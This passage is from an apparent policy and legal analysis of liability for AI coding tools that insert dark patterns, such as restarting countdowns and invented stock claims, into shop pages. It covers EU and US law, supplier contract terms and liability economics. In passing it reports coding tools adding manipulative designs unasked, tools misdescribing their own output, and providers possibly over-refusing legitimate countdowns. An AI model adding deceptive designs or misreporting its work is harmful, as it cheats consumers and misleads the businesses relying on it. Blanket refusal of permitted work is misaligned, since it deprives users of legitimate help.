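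| What happens to the customer | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Pays €108 for unwanted months | No, this is pure economic loss |
| Gives up personal data on a misleading consent screen | No, although the GDPR has its own right to compensation |
| Loses family photos because faulty code on a print shop's site deletes the only copy | Yes, if the site is a product |
| Feels cheated and angry for a week | No |
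| Develops a diagnosed psychological illness because of the design | Yes, if the claimant can show the defect and the cause |

The new rules drop the old €500 threshold for property damage, so customers can claim for small sums. But the rules do not cover purely financial loss, so a customer who loses €5,000 to a misleading subscription page cannot claim, even though one whose €50 headphones burn out because of a defective charger bought separately can. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly concludes that a company selling an AI agent that handles money under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for the money the agent loses.

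Article 6 also does not affect other liability rules. The customer can still bring a consumer law claim against the shop, though suing over €108 is difficult in practice.

### A claim that might succeed

Suppose the owner of a small betting site asks an AI app builder for pages that "keep players engaged". The tool adds a bonus that appears to expire every few minutes and puts the deposit limit behind six screens. A player gambles more and more and is diagnosed with gambling disorder.

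Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general health and could require treatment. Recital 21 refers to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The Dutch draft law, as Covington points out, does not expressly mention medical recognition, so a Dutch court might accept a wider range of psychological harm.

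If the claim succeeds, the player can recover treatment costs and lost earnings, plus compensation for suffering where national law allows it. The directive also covers other material losses that result from the injury. That excludes money the player lost gambling before becoming ill, but arguably includes money lost later because of the disorder. Some economic loss would then be recoverable, but only by someone who has a diagnosis.

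Causation would probably be the main dispute. The defendants would point to the player's earlier gambling, other betting sites and the many people who used the same pages without becoming ill. But they could not reduce their liability by blaming each other. Under Article 13, the tool provider remains liable to the player in full even if the betting site's owner contributed to the harm, and no contract term can limit the provider's liability to the player.

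A claim over our shop's page would be far weaker. A buried cancellation link may cause stress, but €108 of unwanted charges would rarely cause a diagnosable illness.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national law

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), it was meant to strengthen claimants' procedural position in non-contractual cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could then have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems.

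The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The European Parliament's summary of the file, *AI liability directive*, records that Parliament's internal market committee had called the law premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

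The shop's customers lose little without the proposal. Its disclosure rules would not have applied, because an ordinary coding tool is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. But the proposal let national law determine which losses qualify for compensation, and some countries include lost money.

Germany and France illustrate the difference. The ordinary negligence rule in the German Civil Code protects specific interests, such as health and property, but not a person's wealth as a whole. A customer there would need another basis for a claim, such as the breach of a law meant to protect them or deliberate harm contrary to good morals. The French Civil Code has no such list and requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it.

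A French customer could therefore argue that the tool provider was careless to sell a builder it had never tested for fake countdowns. The customer would have to prove both the carelessness and that it caused the loss, while the provider would argue that the shop's decision to publish was the real cause. No court appears to have decided such a case.

Parliament resumed its argument about AI liability this autumn. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in which Socialist and Green members demanded a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for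 technology, has taken much the same position.

Recent break-ins by AI agents into outside organisations' systems prompted much of this debate, and consumer subscriptions played little part in it. Product liability already covers accidents like an exploding charger. A new law would help the shop's customers only if it specifically covered lost money.

### Is AI output a product in the United States?

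American product liability is mostly state law. Courts usually recognise three kinds of defect: a manufacturing error, a dangerous design and a failure to warn. As in the EU, the claimant must first show that the item at issue is a product, and American courts have long hesitated to treat words as products.

The best-known case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what it was designed for.

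On that reasoning, the shop's restarting clock is easier to attack than its false stock claim, because the clock is a mechanism rather than a sentence. The customer would answer that the builder itself is defective because it produces stock figures without any stock data.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* partly supports that answer. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

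The two are hard to separate in software whose whole function is to write. The ruling also came early in the case, when the court assumed that the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

### Design, warnings and component parts

Many states require someone who alleges a design defect to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. The studies of coding models suggest several safer designs. A provider could remove sales targets from the system prompt, which was associated with a markedly lower rate of dark patterns in Chen and colleagues' experiment, or block countdowns that have no end date. The second change would cost little and hardly reduce the tool's usefulness, so it would be an effective example in court.

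A failure-to-warn claim would argue that the provider should have warned the shop's owners that its tool tends to add dark patterns. ChatGPT gave almost no such warnings to the volunteers in Krauß and colleagues' study. The claim is difficult because the warning would go to the owners, while the customer suffers the loss. The customer would therefore have to show that the owners would have read the warning and changed the page.

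The component-parts rule protects many model developers. A supplier is generally liable only if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. A general-purpose model that can write both honest and dishonest pages looks more like a sound part that someone else has misused. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. A developer that only sells access to its model has done much less, but one that helps a large customer tune the model for sales pages may have substantially participated.

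California's AB 316 prevents all of these companies from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't make their software a product or expand the kinds of harm they must pay for.

### The economic loss rule

Even if the builder were a defective product, an American customer's claim for $108 would normally fail under the economic loss rule. The leading federal case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which faulty turbines on oil tankers damaged only themselves. The companies that chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court held unanimously that product liability does not cover such losses, because buyers can protect themselves through warranties and other contract terms.

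*East River* was a maritime case, so it does not bind state courts, but most states have similar rules. California adopted one in 1965, in a case about a truck that bounced too badly for its owner to use normally.

A negligence claim may run into the same problem. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the trade they lost when residents moved away. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

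The rule generally does not prevent fraud claims, and it does not block claims under the state consumer laws that let customers sue the shop. A buyer can also recover lost money for breach of warranty, but many states require a contract between the buyer and the company being sued, and the shop's customer has no contract with the builder.

### What the social media verdicts decided

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026 over features that keep young people on its apps. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said that Instagram and YouTube were designed to be addictive and had damaged her mental health since childhood. The jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing the apps and in failing to warn users. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%.

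This was a negligence verdict because the judge had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023, so the jury never found that Instagram or YouTube was a defective product. A federal judge handling a parallel group of cases instead looked at each feature separately in 2023 and allowed product claims about some of them, such as inadequate parental controls.

The other jury, in New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading people about the safety of its platforms and for exposing children to harm. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, so it didn't have to prove that a product was defective or that a claimant had been injured.

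The Los Angeles verdict makes the betting-site example more realistic for AI-written pages, because it shows that a jury can blame an interface for a psychological injury. But the verdict does not bind other courts, and the woman's claim concerned her health rather than money. Meta and Google also ran the platforms themselves, while a tool provider could argue that it is one step further away because it supplied the interface to someone else.

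### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design, missing warnings and broken promises. A business that uses an AI system could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

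Its definition of harm is much wider than the EU directive's. It includes financial injury, and also the distortion of someone's behaviour if a reasonable person would find it highly offensive. A customer who paid $108 because of a countdown the builder added might therefore have a claim against the tool provider, if the court accepted that the builder caused the harm.

Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

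### Should product liability cover lost money?

One argument for covering economic loss is that deceptive interfaces typically cause financial loss rather than physical injury, and the present rules exclude that harm. The usual defence of the economic loss rule, that buyers can protect themselves by contract, is also weak here. The ship operators in *East River* could have negotiated better warranties, but the shop's customer has never dealt with the tool provider and had no chance to negotiate.

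Strict liability would also help when each shop is too small to be worth suing, because a consumer association could bring one large claim against the provider instead of a thousand small ones against businesses that may be unable to pay.

Opponents of such liability often quote Benjamin Cardozo, who warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". His warning is a good reason not to compensate everyone who loses trade after a gas leak, but it is less persuasive for subscriptions, because payment records show who paid and how much.

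A better objection is that the customer's loss is largely the shop's gain. William Bishop, a legal scholar, argued in 1982 that many economic losses differ in this way from a broken leg, which makes someone worse off without making anyone else richer. If the tool provider refunds the customer's €108 and the shop keeps the original payment, the shop profits from the page it published. The simplest remedy is for the shop to return the money, with the provider paying only if the shop can't.

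Legislators would also need a new definition of a defect, because courts cannot judge a preselected annual plan by a standard of safety. Without some limit, every disappointed buyer could sue the maker of the software that wrote the sales page. That would be a heavy burden, especially for small developers, who might struggle to find insurance. The Commission must evaluate the new directive by December 2030, including whether such insurance is available, and that would be a natural time to reconsider the directive's list of damage.

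A narrower extension could cover only charges caused by a practice that the UCPD blacklists and that the tool added without being asked. That would avoid most disputes about what counts as a defect, and it would cover the countdown. It might still not cover the €108, because the customers overpaid when the page preselected the annual plan, which may be lawful, and each would have to show that the false deadline stopped them from changing it.

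## How contracts and recourse claims shift the cost

A regulator can fine the two-person shop, and a customer can demand a refund, regardless of the shop's contract with its tool provider. The contract largely determines whether the shop can recover that money from the provider. Under current standard terms, the shop can recover very little and may owe the provider money.

### What the standard terms provide

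Three of the contracts compared here apply to people who use coding tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) cover a service that builds and hosts websites. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover its app builder, and GitHub applies its general terms to individual users of the coding assistant Copilot.

The other two agreements are for companies that build products on someone else's model. The OpenAI services agreement used here is from May 2025. OpenAI has since replaced it with a version that ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, dates to 1 December 2025. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but ConductAtlas gives 17 June 2025 as the effective date of the version it captured.

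| Supplier and version | Who answers for the output | Limit on the supplier's liability | Claims the supplier will cover | Rule on deceptive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Sites, 6 November 2026 | The user, including for legal compliance | Depends on the user's main agreement | None in these terms | No deceptive or misleading dealings with visitors |
| Lovable, 28 August 2026 | The user | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | None | No misleading or unlawful content |
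| GitHub, 27 April 2026 | The user, including for legal compliance | No lost profits or indirect losses | None in these terms | No unlawful use |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | The business customer | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property only | In a separate usage policy |
| OpenAI, services agreement, May 2025 | The business customer | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Intellectual property only | No unlawful use |

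Other suppliers divide responsibility similarly. Under Replit's *Shared responsibility model*, the company secures the platform and the customer is responsible for the application's contents. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for checking whether the output suits its purpose.

With ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI trains the model, sells the tool and hosts the page, but the user guarantees that the site is lawful and must cover OpenAI's losses and lawyers' fees if a visitor sues OpenAI over it. The shop's owners could therefore owe OpenAI money because of a countdown that OpenAI's model wrote.

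OpenAI also says in these terms that it is not the publisher of content "provided by you or your End Users". That may help OpenAI in a dispute with the shop, but it doesn't bind shoppers or regulators, who never agreed to it. The clause also may not cover the countdown, because the shop's owners did not provide it.

OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites*, a help page, tells users to review the preview and make sure the site behaves as they expect. The advice is sensible, but users won't see that a countdown restarts on every reload unless they reload the page.

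Lovable's ban on misleading content has a similar effect. It contains no exception for content that the tool added unasked, so the owners could breach their contract with Lovable by publishing what its software wrote. The section on deceptive behaviour in Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) is mainly aimed at scammers. It lists phishing, impersonation and fake coupon campaigns, but not fake countdowns or hidden cancellation links.

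### Why the indemnities stop at copyright

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. Model developers offer one for their output, but only against claims that it infringes intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still limit the indemnity in this way. GitHub advertises similar protection for Copilot if the customer has turned on a filter for code that duplicates existing code. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, businesses that license its AI services directly get separate terms.

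These indemnities would not cover a fine for a fake countdown. They also have wide exceptions. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products, which is how most finished websites are made.

The copyright indemnities show that a supplier can accept some legal risk from output it has never seen. A tool provider could offer a similar indemnity for consumer-law claims, such as those about a standard checkout that the customer hasn't altered, but none of the five contracts includes one.

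### Suing for breach of contract

Suppose a consumer authority fines the shop €5,000, the shop's lawyer charges €4,000, and the owners refund €32,400 to their 300 customers. The refunds are the hardest part to claim from the provider, because the owners had no right to keep that money. For the refunds, they could claim only real costs, such as goods already sent out. Without the refunds, the loss is roughly €9,000.

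The owners would first have to identify a promise the provider broke. A builder that promised a working sales page has probably kept its promise even if the page is unlawful. Many legal systems imply a duty to provide a service with reasonable care, but suppliers use "as is" clauses to exclude it.

Even if the owners won, a liability cap of 12 months' fees would limit their recovery to €300, about 3% of their loss, assuming they pay the builder €25 a month.

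The customer's indemnity has no such limit. Anthropic and OpenAI exempt indemnities from their liability caps, and Lovable caps only its own liability. A builder's claim against the shop could therefore be far larger than the shop's claim against the builder.

### When a court can ignore the terms

The EU's directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover the shop's owners, who bought the tool for their business. The EU Data Act protects businesses from some unfair terms that a supplier imposes, but only terms about data. For other terms, the shop depends on national law.

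German law is among the most helpful to customers with claims against a supplier. German courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and they generally reject a clause that excludes liability for gross negligence or sets a very low cap for a breach of the contract's essential duties. They will not rewrite such a clause to save the lawful part, so the supplier loses the cap altogether. In France, a judge can disregard a non-negotiable term that creates a significant imbalance between the parties.

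Suppliers can often avoid these rules by choosing another country's law, which businesses are largely free to do in a cross-border contract. Lovable's terms specify Delaware law and Delaware courts. A German shop that accepted them would have to hire an American lawyer to argue over €300, and has waived the right to join a class action. Anthropic's European business customers have agreed to Irish law and arbitration in Dublin. Irish law lets a supplier exclude the implied duty of care and skill from a service contract with another business.

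American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, but in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although parties can still limit damages for an ordinary breach. A provider that carelessly shipped the countdown would keep its cap, but it might lose that cap if it knew the countdown was fake and kept supplying it to shops without telling them.

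### Misrepresentation and the accessibility suits

A claim for misrepresentation avoids many of these obstacles, because courts are reluctant to let a company use its contract to escape liability for deceiving the other party. The owners would need to show that the provider told them something false and that they lost money by relying on it.

Small businesses are already testing such claims against suppliers of accessibility software. Tribeca Skin Center, a dermatology practice in New York, bought a year's subscription to accessiBe's plug-in for $490 in August 2022 and renewed it a year later. After being sued over its website in January 2024, the practice sued accessiBe that June. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that accessiBe made false statements in its advertising, direct marketing, letters to customers and standard contract.

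Dillon Music and Safe Life Defense are now also plaintiffs. According to *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around*, a commentary on the case, all three bought the plug-in because accessiBe claimed it would make their sites fully compliant within 48 hours and protect them from lawsuits. After people sued them anyway, they asked accessiBe for the legal help it had promised.

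Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled in the case on 31 March 2026. The commentary discusses the ruling under the heading "The Fine Print Does Not Save You from Your Own Fraud", which suggests that accessiBe's disclaimers did not defeat the fraud claims.

UserWay, another supplier of accessibility software, faces a similar proposed class action from an online florist. It tried to have the case dismissed, but in February 2026 a court report recommended that key parts continue. Neither suit appears to have led to damages yet. The FTC's $1 million settlement with accessiBe was separate from these suits.

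These customers have a much better argument than our shop because they paid specifically for compliance. An app builder that advertises pages that sell more may be telling the truth, even if those pages include a fake countdown.

The owners could also argue that the provider misled them by not disclosing that its tool often adds fake countdowns. American courts don't usually require a seller to disclose this kind of information to a business customer. German law is stricter about facts that are clearly decisive for the other party, and it doesn't allow a company to exclude liability for intentional wrongdoing in advance. The owners would still have to prove that the provider knew about the tool's behavior.

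The tool itself might have told the owners that their page was legal. Imteyaz and colleagues found that coding tools often describe their own designs inaccurately, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice. But the passenger in that case was a consumer asking about a fare, whereas the shop's owners had agreed to terms warning that the output might be wrong. A court might well decide that they should have checked the tool's answer.

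### Negligence and sharing the bill

The owners could instead argue that the provider was careless to sell a builder it had not tested for fake countdowns. They would then face the rule against claims for purely financial loss, which American courts apply especially readily when the two sides have a contract and could have agreed who would bear the loss. German negligence law has a similar limit. French law compensates financial loss, but a party to a contract must normally sue under that contract.

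Strict product liability would not help the owners, because the new EU directive gives companies no claim and excludes purely financial loss, whoever brings the claim. The provider would also point out that the owners published the page without reloading it once, and a court could reduce any award for that reason.

If the shop and the provider are both liable to the same customers, the shop may be able to make the provider pay a share. Under German law, for example, people jointly liable for the same debt can claim contributions from each other. But this works only if the provider is liable to the customers, which is doubtful under the UCPD and most American laws. In two 1981 cases, the US Supreme Court declined to create a right of contribution under federal statutes that didn't provide one, and the FTC Act and ROSCA don't mention one.

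### Can the shop pass on or insure a fine?

Even a provider with no liability cap might not have to reimburse the €5,000 fine. Many courts are wary of claims for reimbursement because a fine is meant to punish the business that broke the law, and it does so less effectively if someone else pays.

English law strictly limits a company's ability to recover a penalty from others. In *Safeway v. Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket chain from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed for the infringement. An Irish court or arbitrator might find the decision persuasive.

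German law has been more generous to those seeking to recover fines. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a client to recover a fine for a tax offence from the tax adviser who should have prevented it. The shop could argue that it relied on the app builder in the same way, but the builder has usually disclaimed the role that a tax adviser accepts of keeping the client out of legal trouble. The law on company fines is less settled. In February 2025 the same court asked the EU Court of Justice whether a company may recover a competition fine from its own manager.

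Insurance won't always cover the remaining cost. Italy prohibits insurance against administrative fines. California prohibits it for penalties and refunds that state or local prosecutors obtain under the Unfair Competition Law. A policy may still pay for a lawyer or for some private claims, depending on its wording.

### Agencies and model developers

A shop that hired a web agency is in a better position. The agency sold it a professional service, and German courts have generally expected advertising agencies to check that their campaigns are lawful or to warn the client. The shop can also sue a local business, whose contract may not cap liability.

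The agency then has the same difficulty with the tool provider that the shop would have had. The agency paid €300 for the tool and promised its client a proper website, but received no such promise from the provider. Small agencies that use these tools take on a risk they may not have factored into their prices.

A tool provider that wants to recover its losses from the model developer has also accepted output "as is". Anthropic requires its business customers to evaluate outputs before using them and to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. The liability cap is less of an obstacle here, though. If a tool provider that pays a developer €20 million a year could show that the developer had broken a promise, it could claim up to €20 million in direct losses.

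Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from its business customers than OpenAI did under its May 2025 agreement. Anthropic's customers must indemnify it for claims about their inputs or about uses that break certain rules, except to the extent that Anthropic itself broke the law. OpenAI's customers had to indemnify it against any claim related to their applications. A builder using OpenAI's model would therefore have had to cover OpenAI in a suit over the shop's page, and could then have tried to recover the money from the shop.

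### Consent banners and ready-made dark patterns

Shops bought unlawful designs from software suppliers long before language models could write them. Consent-banner software is a close comparison because its suppliers also choose the default design for customers who know little about the law.

In *On Dark Patterns and Manipulation of Website Publishers by CMPs* (2022), Michael Toth, Nataliia Bielova and Vincent Roca set up ten consent services from five companies on an empty test website. The default banners often broke the law, and some settings could make a banner unlawful. The researchers also found that the suppliers used manipulative design on website owners as well as visitors, steering the owners towards paid plans.

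Website operators mostly faced the legal consequences. In August 2022 the privacy group noyb filed 226 complaints about deceptive banners made with OneTrust's software, all against the websites using it rather than against OneTrust. The retailer Todd Snyder also paid in the Californian case about its faulty privacy tool. One exception is the advertising association IAB Europe, which the Belgian data protection authority fined €250,000 in 2022 over its industry-wide rules for recording consent.

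In a 2019 crawl of shopping sites, Mathur and colleagues found 22 third parties that sold ready-made dark patterns to shops, including messages about other customers' purchases. Some of these sellers openly advertised that their software could invent the purchases. No regulator seems to have brought a case against any of the 22 over these features, although a product sold for inventing orders comes close to what Ferguson said the FTC could prohibit.

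The comparison is less useful for the shop's own claim. A shop that installed software to invent orders knew what it was buying, so a court would be unlikely to help it recover a fine from the seller. The owners of the two-person shop, by contrast, asked only for more sales and didn't know the countdown was fake. That makes them more sympathetic claimants, but it doesn't remove the €300 cap.

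## What each allocation of liability does to the incentive to align coding tools

Standard contracts leave most of the cost of an unlawful page with the two-person shop, which has little influence over how its coding tool behaves. Allocating liability differently might give someone a stronger reason to fix the tool. For more than half a century, lawyers and economists have studied how liability affects the incentive to prevent harm, mostly using road accidents and factory smoke as examples.

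### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider", pay for it. That party will then pay for prevention whenever prevention costs less than the harm. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff added that liability should fall on the party best placed to compare these costs and act on the comparison.

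For the restarting countdown, that party is almost certainly the tool provider, which can correct the fault once for every customer. The same is true of a stock figure the model invented, but not of one the owners typed in wrongly.

Liability changes behaviour only if the liable party expects to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that people take too little care when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. A shop with €10,000 in assets would treat its 300 customers' €32,400 loss as a risk of €10,000.

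Many violators also escape detection. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1998 that damages should rise to offset this, so that if one violator in 20 has to pay, it pays 20 times the harm. That works against a large company but not against a shop that could barely pay the original sum.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurance is the usual example, but a supplier has a similar incentive when its customers have promised to cover its losses. Insurance can also encourage care if the insurer charges careless customers more. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars, records doubts that this will happen with AI. To encourage care, insurers would have to price the risks accurately or help customers reduce them, and insurance does not seem to have improved security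 practices much in cybersecurity, a comparable field. For a coding tool, an insurer would first need to know how often the tool produces unlawful pages.

### An invented market of 10,000 shops

The figures in this example are invented. The customers of one app builder run 10,000 subscription sites. The tool has put an unlawful pattern on 3,000 of them (30%), and each of those sites costs its subscribers €2,000, for a total harm of €6 million.

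The tool provider could spend €300,000 on a better system prompt, more testing and a block on countdowns without an end date. This would cut the rate to 10% and prevent €4 million of harm. Alternatively, each shop could pay a lawyer €700 to review its page, which would cut that site's rate to 5%. The review would prevent an expected €500 of harm (25% of €2,000), which is less than it costs, so no shop would buy it.

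The provider is clearly the least-cost avoider, but making it liable may not be enough to get the fix made. Suppose authorities and claimants sanction only 5% of violations, each time for a sum equal to the harm. Total expected sanctions are then €300,000 without the fix and €100,000 with it. The fix would save the liable parties €200,000 but cost €300,000, so nobody would pay for it, whoever is liable.

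| Chance that a violation leads to a sanction | What the €300,000 fix saves the liable parties | What a €700 review saves one shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €200,000 | €25 |
| 7.5% | €300,000 | €37.50 |
| 50% | €2 million | €250 |
| 100% | €4 million | €500 |

The fix pays for itself once the chance of a sanction exceeds 7.5%. An authority is unlikely to reach that level by inspecting 10,000 small sites one at a time, but it could audit the tool that produced them. If the audit raised the chance of a sanction to 50%, a liable provider would make the fix because it would save €2 million. The audit would achieve less if only the shops were liable, because the authority would still have to bring roughly 1,500 separate cases.

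The example leaves out the money shops earn from dark patterns. If the €2,000 is what customers overpaid, the fix costs an average shop €400 in revenue and, at a 5% chance of a sanction, saves it only €20 in expected penalties. A shop that cared only about profit would prefer the unfixed tool. A provider that aligned its tool could therefore lose customers to one that did not, unless its competitors faced the same liability.

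### If only the deploying business pays

Making only the business liable would encourage owners to do checks that they now skip, such as reloading the page and trying to cancel a subscription. These take a few minutes and cost much less than a €700 review. Owners would also be more careful with facts that only they know, such as their stock and the real end of a sale. They might hesitate to ask for yet another version that sells more.

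They could do little about the system prompt, the model's training or code they cannot read, but in theory they could still influence the provider as customers. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is liable. If a sanction were certain, each shop in the example would gain €400 from the fix, and the provider could cover the cost of the fix by charging each shop €30 more.

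Shops can strike that bargain only if they know which tools produce unlawful pages. At present they see a preview and a price, and they accept standard terms. Holding only the business liable would therefore improve tools mainly if someone published reliable comparisons and enforcement was frequent enough for shops to care.

The side effects would fall on the smallest businesses. A chain with a legal department can check its pages at a modest cost per sale, while a shop run by two people must either pay more for legal advice than it is worth to them or take the risk. But this allocation has a considerable advantage. Because every page has a publisher, a consumer can pursue the shop even if its owners generated the page at home with a free model from an anonymous developer.

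### If the tool provider pays

A liable provider would have good reason to revise its defaults. It would examine instructions such as "Minimize shopping cart abandonment", one of the nine sales targets in Chen and colleagues' business-oriented system prompt. It could also require a real end date for every countdown and link low-stock messages to stock records. These changes would reach customers who had never heard of dark patterns.

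The provider would have less reason to worry about anything it could blame on the customer. It might also give up some control to reduce its liability, for example by exporting code instead of hosting pages. That would be bad for consumers, because only the shop could then remove a false countdown.

Shop owners might become careless if the provider paid for everything. The law could limit this by letting the consumer recover from the provider, and letting the provider then recover from the shop if the shop supplied false information or ignored a specific warning. The consumer would not have to wait while the two businesses argued over fault.

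Over-refusal is a more serious side effect. A liable provider pays for the harm a misleading page does, while most of the benefit of a harmless page goes to the shop, so the provider might block every countdown, including one for a sale that really ends at midnight. Lawfare's report notes that over-refusal can make AI less useful without making it safer. Having the tool ask the shop owner when the sale ends would avoid most of the problem, but a simple block is quicker to build.

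Liability would also be harder on small tool providers. In the invented example, a builder with only 500 sites would spend €300,000 on the same fix to prevent €200,000 of harm. It would do better to buy a checker from someone else or use a model that already avoids dark patterns. If neither existed, strict liability might drive it out of the market and leave the business to larger competitors.

The FTC cancelled its Rytr order partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. That objection is weaker for coding tools, because a liable provider could fix the defect cheaply and keep selling the product.

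### If the model developer pays

The model developer can change what the model learns. The developer could remove or label manipulative examples in the training data, reward honest pages, test coding behaviour before release and warn tool providers about remaining problems. One improvement could benefit every tool that runs on the model.

Suppose ten builders like the one in the example use the same model. Ten separate fixes at €300,000 each would cost €3 million. If the model's developer could achieve the same reduction through training for €2 million, it would be the least-cost avoider. But if only one builder used the model, the provider's €300,000 fix would be far cheaper. Who the least-cost avoider is also depends on whether training works as well as changes to the tool, which nobody seems to have measured for dark patterns.

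The model developer cannot easily control a system prompt full of sales targets or a template that another company added later. If the developer alone were liable, tool providers could keep those targets and let it pay for the results. The developer would probably respond with stricter contracts and broad refusals. Its refusals could be cruder than a tool provider's, because it knows less about the shop and its rules would affect every product built on the model.

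Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken this allocation further. Their developers cannot see most of the pages the models produce or update every copy, and users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. Some developers may be outside the practical reach of EU or US courts, or unable to pay damages. If liability made commercial models more cautious, businesses that wanted pressure tactics could switch to open-weight ones.

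A company that sells a tool based on the downloaded model could often still be sued. The only case with no commercial supplier to sue is when the shop runs the model itself.

### If liability follows control or knowledge

Dividing liability by control would make each party pay for the harm it could have prevented. The provider would pay for a countdown its tool added, and the shop would pay for a false stock figure its owners typed. The model developer might pay if its model kept inventing deadlines despite clear instructions not to.

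Splitting liability also splits the incentive to fix the tool, so an allocation that seems fair could leave nobody with enough at stake to act. In the invented example, the provider makes the fix only if its share of liability multiplied by the chance of a sanction exceeds 7.5%. If the chance of a sanction is 50%, a share above 15% is enough. At 10%, the share must exceed 75%, and at 5% even full liability is too little.

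Fault and causation are also hard to prove when producers cannot easily foresee an AI system's errors and users' duties to monitor it are unclear, as *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2023) discusses. A shop owner and an app builder could spend more than €2,000 arguing over who caused the countdown. Joint liability would at least let the customer collect the full amount from either of them before they settle that dispute.

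If liability depends on what a provider knew, the provider has a strong reason to respond to complaints, but also a reason not to look for problems. A provider that tests its tool and finds 3,000 unlawful pages has created evidence against itself and can no longer say it did not know. The FTC's standard, which covers a supplier that has "reason to know", reduces the benefit of not testing if courts are willing to consider what the provider would have learned from inexpensive tests it chose not to run.

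Some recent proposals would judge the system's record instead. Lawfare's report describes one by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all human and AI actors doing the same work. A court could apply this test to a coding tool without asking what the provider knew about any particular shop. But the court would need a good estimate of how often sales pages break the law, and if they often do, the test would excuse a bad tool. Another proposal, by Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, would require less care from a developer the more reasonably its AI system behaved, which would reward developers for the behaviour itself.

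None of these allocations is best for every feature. The case for provider liability is strongest when the tool adds false claims or hidden code by default. The shop would still be answerable to its customers and responsible for the facts it supplies. The case for developer liability is weaker unless the developer also sells the tool or helped tune it for sales pages.

### Audits, safe harbours, warnings and logs

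#### Testing the defaults

An auditor can ask a coding tool for the same ordinary subscription page a few hundred times, then count the false claims and try to cancel each subscription. This takes less work than finding the shops that used the tool. Lin argues that existing detection methods work on finished products and that no systematic framework yet ranks the tools by what they produce by default. Lin also proposes "Ethical Unit Tests", automatic checks that could, for example, reject a page if cancelling takes much more effort than signing up.

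A fixed checklist would miss some problems. Chen and colleagues had to add a pattern they called "no way back" to their list of low-level dark patterns after it appeared in more than 30 components. Auditors would need people to review some pages. They would also have to keep some of the test prompts secret, or providers could tune their tools to them.

Lin also expects compliance to become a competitive advantage, because safe defaults would save businesses the cost of checking pages themselves. That is plausible for shops that value their reputation or fear a sanction. But if enforcement is rare, a published score could help an unscrupulous shop find the tool that writes the most aggressive pages.

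#### Protection for tested tools

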